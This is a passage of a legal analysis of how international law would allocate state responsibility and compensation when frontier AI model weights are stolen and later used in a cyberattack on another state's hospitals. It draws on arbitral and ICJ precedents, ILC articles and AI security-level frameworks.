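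The final award of 1930, also published as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1933), required Germany to pay in full for losses during the retreat only as far as the town of Humbe. The commander had no reason to think that a victorious enemy would stop, so the withdrawal to Humbe was a necessary result of the battle, but going further was his own choice. Germany also had to pay for cattle that died because Portugal had rushed its troops to the frontier after the earlier attacks. It did not have to pay in full for a distant post that the Portuguese abandoned nearly three weeks after the battle, because the revolt was the immediate reason they left.

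This case gives State C considerable support. Germany owed something for the revolt even though the rebels acted deliberately and for their own reasons. The arbitrators asked what Germany should have expected, not whether anyone else had made a free choice. But Germany had attacked a neutral country, whereas State A only failed to prevent a theft. Since Germany paid very little for the revolt, State A might expect to pay even less.

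State A could rely on another passage in the 1930 award. Portugal had also claimed for goods that disappeared from German-occupied Belgium, and argued that the unlawful invasion was enough to make Germany liable. The arbitrators answered that the invasion had provided the occasion for the losses but was not their cause, which had to be a specific requisition, seizure or act of destruction. State A could argue that its weak security likewise provided the occasion for the attack on the hospitals but did not cause it. The passage is less general than it looks, though, because the arbitrators could award compensation only for acts committed by German authorities and insisted on strict proof of each one.

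### When several causes produce one loss

If State A's failure was a cause and the damage was not too remote, State A would have difficulty limiting what it owes to a share of the damage. It could argue that its carelessness contributed ten per cent and the thieves and attackers ninety, but according to the Commission's commentary, international practice does not support reducing reparation because of concurrent causes, except where the victim was itself at fault. The Commission adds that the case for full reparation is even stronger when the other cause is a private person or a flood, because there may then be no other state to pursue.

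The exception is damage that can be separated from the rest. Suppose the group attacked ten hospitals, two of them with old stolen passwords before it obtained the model. State A owes nothing for those two, because its failure did not contribute to that damage. It cannot divide the losses at the other eight according to how blameworthy each party was.

The Commission supports this with the Zafiro claim, which arose from the Spanish-American War. The Zafiro was a merchant ship that the American navy had bought as a supply vessel. On 4 May 1898, three days after the battle of Manila Bay, it was tied up beside a British company's wharf at Cavite, in the Philippines. The Spanish had left and nobody was keeping order. The naval officer on board and the captain went to look at the Spanish gun batteries, and the first mate let half of the Chinese crew go ashore. The crew looted the houses of the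 company's British employees.

A British-American tribunal decided the claim in 1925, and its award is published in the United Nations collection of arbitral decisions. The tribunal held the United States responsible because the ship was part of its naval force, and because it was highly culpable to let that crew ashore unsupervised when looting was certain. It accepted that Filipino insurgents had done part of the damage and that the company's own Chinese workers had probably done some too. But nobody could tell who had taken what, and the tribunal did not think Britain should have to prove it, so it held the United States liable for the whole loss.

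That helps State C, although the award is not quite as generous as the Commission's rule. The tribunal refused to allow interest because others had done a considerable part of the damage. The claimants had waited 27 years, and at the five per cent a year that the Naulilaa arbitrators allowed, interest would have more than doubled what they received. Although the tribunal did not call it a reduction, refusing interest substantially reduced what the United States had to pay, on account of other people's looting.

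A much larger example followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council declared Iraq liable under international law for any direct loss resulting from the invasion and occupation, and set up the UN Compensation Commission to handle claims. The Commission's Governing Council decided that direct loss included the results of military operations by either side, so if a bomb from the coalition fighting Iraq destroyed a house in Kuwait, the owner could claim compensation from Iraq. Direct loss also included losses from the breakdown of civil order in either country, so the deliberate acts of looters did not break the causal chain either.

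The coalition's pilots acted deliberately and on behalf of other states, so this strongly supports the view that a deliberate act need not end a wrongdoer's liability. But the Governing Council refused to compensate losses due solely to the UN trade embargo on Iraq, although an embargo was at least as foreseeable as a bombing campaign. The Council was a political body applying a resolution about a war of aggression, and its distinction between bombing and embargo losses partly reflected policy. State A could fairly object that rules made for a state that invaded its neighbour should not apply to a state that failed to inspect a company.

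### How solid is the Commission's rule?

A handful of cases is weak support for a rule that could make State A pay for all the damage from someone else's attack. In the Corfu Channel case, nobody argued for a reduction because Albania took no part in the hearing on the amount. In the Tehran hostages case, the International Court of Justice never set a sum. The Zafiro tribunal was dealing with a problem of proof, and it did not award interest. The Naulilaa arbitrators, at least for indirect damage, reduced the award because outside causes predominated, although the Commission says tribunals do not do this. The Commission cites Naulilaa on foreseeability but does not mention the reduction in its discussion of concurrent causes.

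It also relied on national law. The commentary quotes a comparative study by Tony Weir, who found it a very general rule that a wrongdoer must pay for all the harm it helped cause, even if somebody else is also liable. The United States once argued before the International Court of Justice that this rule was substantially the same in all civilized countries. Nollkaemper is more sceptical about borrowing from national law, at least on the standard of causation, because legal systems differ too much to yield a general principle.

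Plakokefalos (2015), in *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination*, argues that international courts have been so confused about causation in cases of overdetermination that their decisions are unconvincing. He uses the term for any harm with several causes, whether they are other wrongdoers, natural events or the victim's own conduct. He wants courts to state a causal test and apply it openly, so that governments can predict the outcome and argue the relevant points. A court that skipped this step in the hospital case could reach almost any result by calling the damage "direct" or "indirect".

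Lanovoy uses foreseeability to answer this question. *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis with the same title as his article, is more cautious. It accepts that a causal link is a general principle of law, but finds no substantial basis for treating directness, proximity or foreseeability as one. It recommends studying what courts have done, and finds that they resolve recurring problems in similar ways. On that approach, State C should look for awards in which a state paid for creating an opportunity that others exploited, rather than spend much effort proving that one test is the law.

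Scholars also disagree about when causation matters. *Causation and International State Responsibility* (2012), an Amsterdam working paper, argues that it matters only for damage and reparation, not for whether a state committed a wrongful act. The Cambridge thesis disputes this and finds many decisions in which causation was a condition of responsibility itself. The difference could matter to a government that mainly wants a ruling rather than reparation. If the working paper is right, State C could win that ruling without tracing the stolen file to any hospital.

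Recent climate cases support the same conclusion. Nollkaemper describes how courts have found states responsible for contributing to climate change without proof that a particular country's emissions caused a particular flood. The courts relied on general evidence of causation and on duties to act. He finds that this approach has worked better for establishing responsibility than for dividing up compensation, a problem courts have yet to solve, so the comparison probably won't help State C recover much money.

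The Commission's rule is probably still the right starting point. Its main justification is fairness to the victim, who should not go without compensation because one of two wrongdoers is out of reach. But few cases support the rule, so a tribunal that thought full compensation too harsh on a merely careless state could award less, most likely by treating part of the damage as too remote.

### From the stolen file to the hospitals

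State C would have its strongest claim if State B had used the model itself. A government that steals a model presumably means to use it, and State A's main reason to guard the weights would be to keep them from hostile actors. If State B attacked State C's hospitals with the stolen copy, the only step between the theft and the damage would be State B's decision to attack. State A would probably remain liable under the foreseeability and purpose tests, assuming it had owed State C a duty to prevent the theft. Its liability under the directness test would be more doubtful.

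In the hospital case, State B gave the file to a contractor and the copy leaked, but State B did not attack anyone. State A could not have known which contractor State B would choose or how well that contractor would protect its systems. But leaks of stolen software are not unusual, as EternalBlue showed, so a court could easily find that a leak of some kind was foreseeable.

The attack is the hardest step, because a group with no ties to either state chose to commit a crime. State C can say that AI companies warn of cyberattacks in their own risk documents and that attackers have closed hospitals before. It would add that the rebels in Angola in the Naulilaa case also had no ties to Germany. State A would answer that the Naulilaa arbitrators dealt with one reaction to one battle, whereas the damage here required a theft, then a leak, then an attack.

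A harm can be unlikely to follow from a theft even when each step leading to it is quite foreseeable. Suppose that before the break-in, officials in State A would have given even odds to each of three steps: a theft leading to a leak, a hostile group obtaining a leaked copy, and such a group attacking hospitals. The chance of all three following a theft is only one in eight. Harm can be foreseeable without being likely, and a government may have to guard against a one-in-eight chance of many deaths. But State C can be right that each step was foreseeable and still have trouble showing that the attack was a foreseeable result of the theft.

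Under the purpose test, the result depends on which duty State A breached. If the duty arose from the right to life and was meant to protect people abroad from dangerous models, deaths in a hospital attack are the harm it was meant to prevent, and the leak matters less. If State A had only promised to protect foreign investors' trade secrets, the deaths fall outside that promise. Proving a broad duty to protect people abroad is State C's hardest task, but it would also establish much of its case on causation.

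A court that applied the directness test strictly would probably reject the claim for the hospital attack. The toolkit scenario about stolen hacking tools supports this result, since its analysis treated the leak as only a remote cause of the later damage. A court that preferred foreseeability might follow Naulilaa and award a modest sum for the kind of harm that State A should have expected, but nothing for its extraordinary extent. Full compensation from State A seems the least likely outcome when the attackers had no part in the theft.

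State C must also prove that the attackers could not have done the same damage with a freely available model, because otherwise the theft was not a factual cause of it. This becomes harder to prove as freely available models catch up with the stolen one. State C's case would be strongest if the attack came within weeks of the leak and used an ability that no public model had. If the attack came three years later, State A might not have caused any of the damage, even if investigators found the stolen weights on the attackers' machines.

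The analysis is simpler if State A's breach was failing to warn others after it learned of the leak. State C then does not have to prove that State A's poor security led to the theft. It has to show that hospitals would have used a warning to protect themselves, and that this would have prevented some of the damage. The attackers' choice to attack is a weak excuse for State A, because an attack is the danger it failed to warn about. This claim does not cover damage that even a well-prepared hospital would have suffered.

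State C's own reactions can also affect what is owed. If a hospital disconnects its computers and sends patients elsewhere because it has good reason to think the attackers are still inside, the resulting loss resembles Portugal's losses on the way to Humbe. If managers keep the wards closed for another month after engineers have declared the systems safe, the further loss results from their own choice. The Commission's commentary reaches a similar result through mitigation, under which even an innocent victim is expected to act reasonably to limit its loss. A victim that fails to do so breaches no duty, but it cannot recover the damage it could have avoided.

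### Two responsible states and one bill

If State A and State B are both responsible for the damage, State C may want to claim from each. Under Article 47 of the ILC Articles, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but may not recover more compensation than the damage it suffered. The article leaves open any right of one responsible state to recover from the others.

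The article does not strictly fit this case, because the two states committed separate wrongful acts that contributed to one injury. State B took the weights and let them leak, and State A failed to protect them. The result should be much the same, because each state is responsible for its own conduct, neither owes less because the other also contributed to the injury, and compensation covers only damage actually suffered. In the argument to the International Court of Justice that the International Law Commission quotes, the United States said that in national law the victim may sue any or all of the wrongdoers but can collect "only the full amount of his damage".

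Suppose the attack cost State C 90 million euros, all of which counts as injury caused by both states. State C could claim the whole 90 million from either State A or State B. If State B had already paid 60 million, State C could claim only the remaining 30 million from State A. If State A paid everything, it could try to recover a share from State B. The ILC Articles do not specify how large that share should be or which court could order State B to pay it.

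In practice State A might never get it, because State B probably cannot be made to pay. The rule moves that risk from State C to State A, the state that was robbed, which strengthens the objection that the rule blames the victim.

State A's position could be even worse if the espionage was lawful. State B might then owe nothing for the theft, so State A could not demand a contribution from it. State A itself would still owe the same amount. The Commission reasons that reparation stays full even when the concurrent cause is a flood, for which no state is responsible, and it is hard to see why a lawful theft should reduce it.

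### Can the thief complain about the lock?

When State A claims against State B for the theft, the firm's weak security may also affect the reparation owed. Article 39 requires a tribunal to take account of wilful or negligent conduct that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by "any person or entity in relation to whom reparation is sought". If State A claims for the firm's losses, the firm's carelessness counts even though it is not an act of State A. State B would not have to show that State A's regulators had done anything wrong.

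State B could therefore argue that the firm should bear part of the loss because it left the file on a poorly protected server. Article 39 affects only reparation, so if the theft was unlawful, the firm's poor security does not make it lawful.

Article 39 requires a tribunal to take the firm's negligence into account, with no exception for deliberate wrongs. Many people will think that State B should still get no reduction, because the carelessness did not invite the theft and a reduction would give thieves a reason to look for easy targets. English courts reason this way in fraud cases, where a defendant who deliberately deceived someone cannot plead that the victim was careless. But Article 39 does not fix a percentage, and the Commission's commentary makes the weight of negligence depend on how far it contributed to the damage and on the other circumstances. A tribunal could therefore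 decide that ordinary carelessness counts for very little against a planned operation by an intelligence service. It would have less sympathy for a firm that had ignored repeated warnings about the same server.

The effect of the firm's weak security also depends on the remedy. Weak security is a reason to reduce payment for the firm's lost business, but it should not affect a demand that State B delete its copies. It also has little bearing on the insult to State A. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration, which followed the sinking of a Greenpeace ship by French agents in New Zealand, the tribunal recognised that a later French breach had injured New Zealand's dignity and prestige, apart from any financial loss. A violation of State A's sovereignty could be an injury of that kind.

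State A must also limit its losses once it knows of the theft. A panel of the UN Compensation Commission told a claimant that it was "not only permitted but indeed obligated" to take reasonable steps to do so. The firm can replace stolen credentials, close the route that State B used and stop the thieves from taking the next model. If it leaves that route open and loses a second file, State B has a much better argument for paying less for the second.

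State B cannot use State A's weak security against State C. Article 39 concerns the fault of the victim making the claim, and State C was not guarding the weights. State A's carelessness is a concurrent cause of State C's harm, which does not reduce what State C is owed. State C would recover less only because of failures on its own side, for instance if its hospitals had ignored a security update for two years that would have kept the attackers out. Either State A or State B could raise such a failure.

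## What if the intelligence service would have succeeded anyway?

Whatever State C did, State A can also argue that a determined intelligence service would have taken the weights even from a well-guarded firm, so State A's own failures made no difference. It might use this argument to deny that it breached a duty, or that any breach caused State C's loss. The International Court of Justice (2007) addressed both questions in its ruling on the Srebrenica genocide. It held that Serbia had breached its duty but owed no compensation, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have stopped the killings.

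### Serbia's failure to prevent genocide

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the enclave of Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. Bosnia had already sued the government in Belgrade under the Genocide Convention, the first time one country had sued another under that treaty (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

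Belgrade had long given the Bosnian Serbs political, military and financial help, but the Court did not find that Serbia had committed genocide or been complicit in it. Complicity would have required proof that Belgrade kept helping once it knew that genocide was about to happen. The Bosnian Serb leaders decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before the killings, most of which took place between 13 and 16 July, and Bosnia could not show that anyone had told Belgrade of the decision.

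The duty to prevent genocide arises once a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. The state must then use all means reasonably available, and is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that might have helped prevent it. How much the state must do depends on its capacity to influence those likely to commit genocide, which varies with distance, political ties and what the law allows.

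A state cannot escape this duty by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court reasoned that such a claim is generally hard to prove, and that several states, each doing its part, might together have prevented what one could not.

Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the treaty, and in April 1993 the Court had ordered it to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide. On 14 July 1995 a European Union negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern about Srebrenica. Serbia did nothing and later pleaded that it had been powerless. The Court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Judges Shi and Koroma, who were both in the majority, wrote in their joint declaration that such a finding requires a clear moment at which the state could have acted but did not.

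If State A owed State C a duty like this one, it could not deny the breach by showing that State B's spies were highly skilled. State C would have to identify a step State A could have taken, such as acting on an inspector's report that any engineer could copy the weights unnoticed.

The Court's point about combined efforts also matters here, because more than one country hosts frontier AI firms. State A cannot excuse itself by arguing that State B would have stolen from a similar firm in State D if State A's own firm had been secure. If States A and D had both been careful, State B might have ended up with nothing.

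State C could not simply apply this reasoning to AI, though. The Court limited it to the Genocide Convention and declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent violations of international law by others. Genocide is also an exceptional crime, and a court might be more lenient with a state that failed to prevent a theft.

### Why Serbia paid nothing

Whether Serbia's efforts would have prevented the genocide was irrelevant to breach but decisive for compensation. The International Court of Justice said it could order payment only if it could conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Serbia could and should have used its influence, but the evidence did not show that this would have been enough.

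Bosnia therefore received satisfaction, a form of reparation that acknowledges a wrong without necessarily involving money. Here it was a declaration that Serbia had broken its obligation. The judges decided by thirteen votes to two that this was appropriate and that compensation was not. They also declined to order Serbia to guarantee that it would not repeat the breach.

The decision on compensation is a slightly weaker precedent than the vote suggests. Bosnia had based its claim on the assumption that the Court would find Serbia responsible for the genocide itself. According to an article summarised in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, Bosnia had not explicitly asked for compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide.

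The test is also very hard for victims to meet. If a state does nothing, there is little evidence of how the wrongdoers would have responded to an effort to stop them. Serbia's inaction proved the breach, but also made it harder to prove what action would have achieved. State A could benefit in the same way if it had never inspected the firm or tested its defences.

On this precedent, State C might win a declaration that State A had failed in its duty but get no money for the hospitals. State C would have a better chance with a complaint that State A failed to warn it after the theft, because whether a warning would have protected the hospitals does not depend on how State B's spies would have reacted to better security.

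### Uganda and the reversed burden of proof

Fifteen years later, Uganda relied on the Srebrenica judgment and lost. From August 1998 to June 2003 its army operated unlawfully in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where several other armies and many rebel groups were also fighting. In 2005 the Court held Uganda responsible for serious violations and found that it had occupied Ituri, a north-eastern district. The two governments could not agree on reparation, so the DRC asked the Court to decide the amount.

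In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the International Court of Justice held that Uganda could owe reparation for a particular injury in Ituri unless it showed that the injury did not result from its failure in its duty of vigilance as the occupier. That duty required Uganda to prevent abuses even by rebels acting on their own account, and the 2005 judgment had already found that it failed to do so. Uganda had wanted the DRC to bear the burden of proof, arguing that rebels and other third parties would have caused the same damage even if Uganda had taken every necessary measure.

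The Court rejected the comparison with Srebrenica because the 2007 judgment concerned only the duty under the Genocide Convention and Serbia had not been an occupying power. The Court still required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, but said the link required may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury.

Outside Ituri, Uganda did not control the rebel groups and had not breached a duty of vigilance over them, so it owed no reparation merely because they had caused damage. It had unlawfully supported some of them, but the DRC still had the ordinary burden of showing that this support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of each kind of injury. Ori Pomson points out in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* that the judges gave little indication of how they applied this test, except when dealing with the recruitment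 of child soldiers.

Ugandan and Rwandan forces had fought each other in Kisangani, a city outside Ituri, so the Court had to consider injuries with several wrongdoers, although it had no jurisdiction over Rwanda. The judges said that one of several actors may sometimes have to repair the whole injury, and that in other situations a court should divide the injury among them. They did not explain how to tell these situations apart. They cited the International Law Commission's commentary for both, so they may have meant only the familiar exception for damage that a court can separate.

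The Court also rejected the DRC's claim that Uganda should pay 45 per cent of certain damage caused together with other states and groups. The DRC said this figure matched the share of its territory under Ugandan influence, but the Court found no basis for it in law or fact. State C should therefore avoid asking for a percentage based on how much influence State A has over the AI industry.

### The 325 million dollar award

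Uganda had to pay $325 million in five annual instalments. Of this, $225 million was for harm to people, $60 million for natural resources and $40 million for property. The DRC got nothing for damage to its wider economy, because it had not shown a sufficiently direct and certain link between that damage and Uganda's conduct. State C would probably face the same problem if it claimed for lost economic growth after the hospital attacks.

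The award was low for the scale of the harm. The evidence suggested that Uganda was responsible for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. Even if the whole $225 million had been for those deaths, it would have come to at most $22,500 per death, and it also had to cover injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and mass displacement.

The Court said it may exceptionally award a "global sum" when a wrongful act has clearly caused injury but the evidence does not show how much. It noted that bodies that accept weaker proof in cases with many victims award less to account for the uncertainty. Pomson objects that these sums concealed the judges' reasoning, since nobody can tell what value they placed on a life or how many victims of rape they counted. Several judges raised similar concerns in their own opinions.

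The reversed burden of proof helped the DRC establish that Uganda had to pay for what third parties did in Ituri, but doubts about the extent of the damage still reduced the amount.

### Does controlling an AI firm resemble occupying a district?

State C would like State A to carry the same burden of proof as Uganda. It could argue that State A, unlike State C, has legal authority over the firm and can send in inspectors and demand its access logs. Poor security may also be the reason evidence is missing, because a firm that keeps no logs cannot reconstruct how the thieves got in. The DRC made a similar argument about Ituri, blaming the occupation for the disappearance of evidence.

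But every government has this kind of authority over the companies on its territory. If that were enough, the burden would shift in nearly every due diligence case, and the Court held in Corfu Channel that territorial control does not shift it. Occupation is different because a foreign army has displaced the government that would otherwise protect people and keep records. Uganda also controlled the district where the rebels did the damage. State A controls the place where the theft happened, but not State B's service, the contractor or the place where the patients died.

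A court is therefore unlikely to reverse the burden just because State A regulates AI firms. The argument for reversing it would be somewhat stronger if State A had taken over running the firm in an emergency and put its own officials in charge of security. But State C could then argue that the security failures were State A's own acts, which would probably help State C more than a comparison with Ituri.

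State C could more realistically ask the court to relax the burden of proof than to reverse it completely. The International Court of Justice said in 2022 that the ordinary burden must be flexible when the respondent is better placed to establish certain facts. On that basis, a court could expect State A to produce its inspection records and explain any gaps, but State C would still have to prove causation overall.

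### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose State B's operation had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding against the firm's actual security. Against the security that a diligent State A would have required, it would have had a 45 per cent chance. If State B ran the operation 100 times, it would succeed 60 times against the weak security and 45 times against the better security. State A's failure therefore accounts for 15 of the 60 thefts:

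(0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

This assumes that the better security would stop every thief the weaker security would stop. That is usually reasonable, but it could be false if, for example, a guard hired to improve security were State B's agent.

Under a but-for test on the balance of probabilities, State C must show that the theft would more likely than not have failed if State A had been diligent. The chance of that is only 25 per cent, so State C gets nothing. Under compensation for a lost chance, a court would instead award 25 per cent of the loss, or 22.5 million euros if the hospital attacks cost 90 million.

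As better security becomes more effective, the result changes abruptly under the but-for test but gradually under the lost-chance approach. Throughout the table, the actual success rate is 60 per cent and the loss is 90 million euros.

| State B's chance against diligent security | Share of thefts due to the failure | Award under the but-for test | Award for the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 25% | Nothing | €22.5 million |
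| 30% | 50% | Nothing | €45 million |
| 20% | 67% | €90 million | €60 million |

To win under the but-for test, State C must therefore show that diligence would have more than halved State B's chance of success. The test in the Srebrenica judgment may be stricter, since the Court required a sufficient degree of certainty and did not say that probability alone would be enough.

The case for the lost-chance approach is that a careless state would, on average, pay for the harm it causes. In the first row, State A would pay 22.5 million euros for each of 60 thefts, or 1.35 billion in total, which is the cost of the 15 thefts that diligence would have prevented. Under the but-for test, it would pay nothing. A government that knew this would have little financial reason to improve security against the most capable spies. The but-for test can also make a state pay too much. In the last row, State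 A would pay for all 60 thefts even though it could have prevented only 40.

The two judgments offer little support for this approach, however. In 2007 the Court accepted that Serbia had significant influence, but awarded Bosnia nothing for the lost chance that Serbia might have used that influence successfully. The Court reserved the global sums it awarded in 2022 for cases where the wrongful act had certainly caused injury and only the amount was in doubt. Here, State A's failure may not have caused State C any injury.

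State A might also argue that the law does not divide damage between concurrent causes. A lost-chance award is compatible with that rule because the award is reduced for doubt about whether the failure was a cause of the damage, not for who was more to blame.

Reversing the burden of proof would not help State C on the first set of figures either. State A could show a 75 per cent chance that the theft would have happened anyway, which is enough on the balance of probabilities. The burden matters more when there are no reliable figures, which is likely in a real case. State B will not disclose how many other ways it had to get in, and tests of the firm's defences show only what the testers could do.

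### Repeated attempts and delay

A single success rate also leaves out repeated attempts, which make it harder to prove that a state's negligence mattered. Suppose State B can make two independent attempts. Its chance of at least one success is 84 per cent against the weak security and about 70 per cent against the better security, so the negligence accounts for only 17 per cent of thefts. With three attempts, the figure falls to 11 per cent.

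Real attempts are not independent, because a firm that catches the first one can close that route and warn others. Better security can also matter by delaying a theft. Suppose it would have kept State B out for another two years, but the group attacked the hospitals six months after the actual theft. Without State A's failure, the group would not have had the model in time for that attack, even if State B would eventually have stolen it. State A could then avoid liability only by showing that the hospitals would have suffered the same damage in some other way.

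### Can AI firms withstand the best attackers?

The real figure, unlike the invented 45 per cent, depends on what good security can achieve. RAND's 2024 report defines five levels of security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. A system at level four, one step above the level meant to stop criminals, can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state attackers. A level-five system could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

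These levels describe what a defence should achieve, and people have since tried to work out how to build it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for level five, written for a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from the leading AI companies. The imagined attacker is equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

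The draft's defence against such an attacker is to cut the firm's research network off from all outside networks and keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves. Physical limits on how fast data can leave an enclave would hinder theft even after other defences failed. At one megabyte per second, for example, a four-terabyte file would take about 46 days to leave. State C could cite such a limit to argue that diligence would have made a difference even though State B's hackers were good enough to get in.

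The task force aims to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. According to the draft, commercial AI chips do not yet have all the necessary protections, and their makers' security plans exclude physical attacks. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between enclaves against a state.

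The companies' own accounts support this. The security measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) were aimed at thieves without state backing. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be highly protected against weight theft by most attackers, but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on physical security to match. Elsewhere Anthropic describes the roadmap's aims as public goals and "not hard commitments".

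Outside assessments are no more reassuring. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly level three, much as the security reviews reported in December did. It also describes how unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April through access given to a contractor. Those users did not take the weights, but they got in without the resources of an intelligence service.

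On this evidence, State A could plausibly argue in late 2026 that no diligence would reliably have stopped a top-priority operation by one of the best intelligence services. It could not argue this about every state operation, because level four is meant to stop routine espionage. If the firm was at level three and State B used a standard operation, better security might well have prevented the theft. State C would therefore want to find out how much effort State B had put in. State C's case would be stronger if State B got in quickly with cheap tools than if it spent a year on the operation and used an undiscovered flaw and a planted employee.

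The argument should also weaken over time. Level-five security takes years to prepare, because companies have to design buildings and chips with it in mind. A government that ignores this in 2026 may be unable to protect the weights in 2029, but it could not rely on that inability, because its breach would be the failure to start earlier.

### Force majeure

A separate defence, force majeure, would excuse State A's breach altogether. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles, conduct is not wrongful if it is due to an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. Greater difficulty or expense is not enough.

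The Commission's commentary accepts that human action, as well as natural disaster, can cause force majeure, and gives the example of a third state's military operations devastating an area. An attack by State B could therefore qualify in principle. If State B's army seized the region where the firm keeps its servers, for example, State A might have no way to protect them.

Ordinary espionage rarely fits this description. An attempt to steal the weights is hardly unforeseen, so State A would have to show that the attack was irresistible. It could not show this if reasonable precautions would have kept State B out.

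Even if State A could not have stopped the attack, it usually could not rely on force majeure. If its duty is to take reasonable steps, force majeure excuses a failure only when it prevents State A from taking those steps. State B's hackers may be able to overcome all of the firm's security, but they do not stop State A's parliament from passing security rules or its inspectors from visiting the firm. If State A took those steps and State B still got in, State A did not breach its duty and does not need an excuse.

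Force majeure would matter more if State A had promised a result, for example in a treaty under which no frontier weights may leave its firms without permission. An unstoppable theft could then make that promise impossible to keep. But Article 23 excludes the defence if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, or if the state accepted the risk of it. A court might well find that a state accepted the risk of theft when it promised, without qualification, to keep weights from foreign spies.

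State A might have to pay even if the defence succeeded. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on force majeure owes compensation for material loss caused by the act. State C could ask for a contribution to its hospitals' repair bills on that basis, but the article sets no rule for when compensation is due or how to calculate it.

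## What changes if the thieves are criminals?

State A's defence that nobody could have stopped the thieves is much weaker if they were an ordinary criminal gang. Suppose a gang with no connection to State B breaks into the firm, copies the weights and sells them online, and the group that attacks State C's hospitals buys a copy. State C must still identify a duty that State A owed it, because the gang's conduct, like the spies', is not attributable to State A. But State C can more easily prove that State A breached that duty and that the breach contributed to the harm. It can also pursue different people for the losses it doesn't recover from State A.

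### Does full reparation follow "all the more strongly"?

The International Law Commission thought that its rule against reducing reparation for concurrent causes should apply all the more strongly if the other cause was the act of private individuals or a natural event such as a flood. Its only stated reason is a remark in brackets that another state "might be held separately responsible".

In the Corfu Channel case, if Yugoslavia laid the mines, Britain could in principle have claimed from Yugoslavia as well as from Albania. A court might therefore have felt less need to make Albania pay for everything, but Albania still had to pay in full. If pirates had laid the mines, Britain would have had no second government to claim from, and any reduction in what Albania owed would have left part of Britain's loss uncompensated.

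The inference only makes it harder for State A to argue for an exception on the ground that criminals were mostly to blame. It does not entitle State C to more money, because full reparation is already the most it can get. State C must still show that the damage was not too remote, and a gang that sells the weights to strangers adds as many steps to the causal chain as a contractor that leaks them.

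The reason behind the inference is sound in law but less reliable in practice. State B may be legally responsible and still avoid paying by denying everything, refusing to appear before an international court and claiming immunity in other countries' courts. Criminals do not have that immunity. If the police catch them with 20 million euros in cryptocurrency, a national court can order them to hand it over. State C might therefore recover more from a rich gang than from State B, although most gangs could not cover the losses from several closed hospitals.

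A better reason for being strict with State A is that it has authority over criminals on its territory but not over a foreign intelligence service. This reason does not explain the Commission's other example, since no government has authority over a flood. It is also weaker when the criminals are abroad. Their own government may have failed to stop them, in which case State C has a second state to pursue and the Commission's reason no longer distinguishes the two kinds of theft.

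### The Tehran hostages

The Commission's example is the Tehran hostages case, the leading authority on a state's failure to protect others against private people. On 4 November 1979, a few hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took the people inside hostage. Iranian guards made no apparent effort to stop them. The embassy repeatedly called for help, but none came.

The United States sued, and the International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980. A few days before the attack, Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States. The judges thought it would go too far to treat this general appeal as authorization for the specific operation. His congratulations to the militants afterwards did not make the attack Iran's act either.

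Iran was responsible for its own inaction. Treaties on diplomatic and consular relations required it to protect the embassy, and the judges found that its authorities knew of this duty and of the embassy's urgent need for help, and had the means to provide it. They had helped before, when an armed group captured the embassy in February 1979 and the government sent Revolutionary Guards, who quickly freed the ambassador and his staff. Three days before the November attack, the police had also protected the building from a large crowd.

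State C could use the same kind of comparison. If State A's police had broken up several bank-robbery gangs but ignored three calls from the AI firm, State A could hardly say it lacked the means to help.

The second stage of the case began on 17 November, when Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would remain as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities endorsed this policy. The judges held that by approving the occupation and deciding to continue it, the authorities made it an act of the Iranian state and made the militants agents of that state.

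The Commission points out that the Court held Iran fully responsible for the detention from the moment it failed to protect the hostages. That supports the Commission's inference, because the judges made no deduction for the militants' part. But the militants acted independently of the government for only the first 13 of the 444 days that the last hostages spent in captivity. Because of Iran's later conduct, the Court did not have to decide how much a government that was only negligent should pay for a long captivity, and it never set a sum for any part of the detention.

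The duty to protect an embassy is also unusually clear and strict. No treaty requires State A to protect AI weights for State C's benefit, so the Tehran case helps State C show what a breach looks like, but not that the duty exists.

### How the two kinds of theft compare

Most of the practical differences favour State C.

| | Foreign intelligence service | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Power to police and punish | State A can arrest agents on its territory and expel diplomats, but cannot give State B's service orders | State A has full power over criminals on its territory, but needs other governments' help with those abroad |
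| Expected skill | High, with time, money and trained agents | Usually lower, with more reliance on familiar weaknesses |
| Showing a breach | Harder, because good security may still fail | Easier, because reasonable security should stop most gangs |
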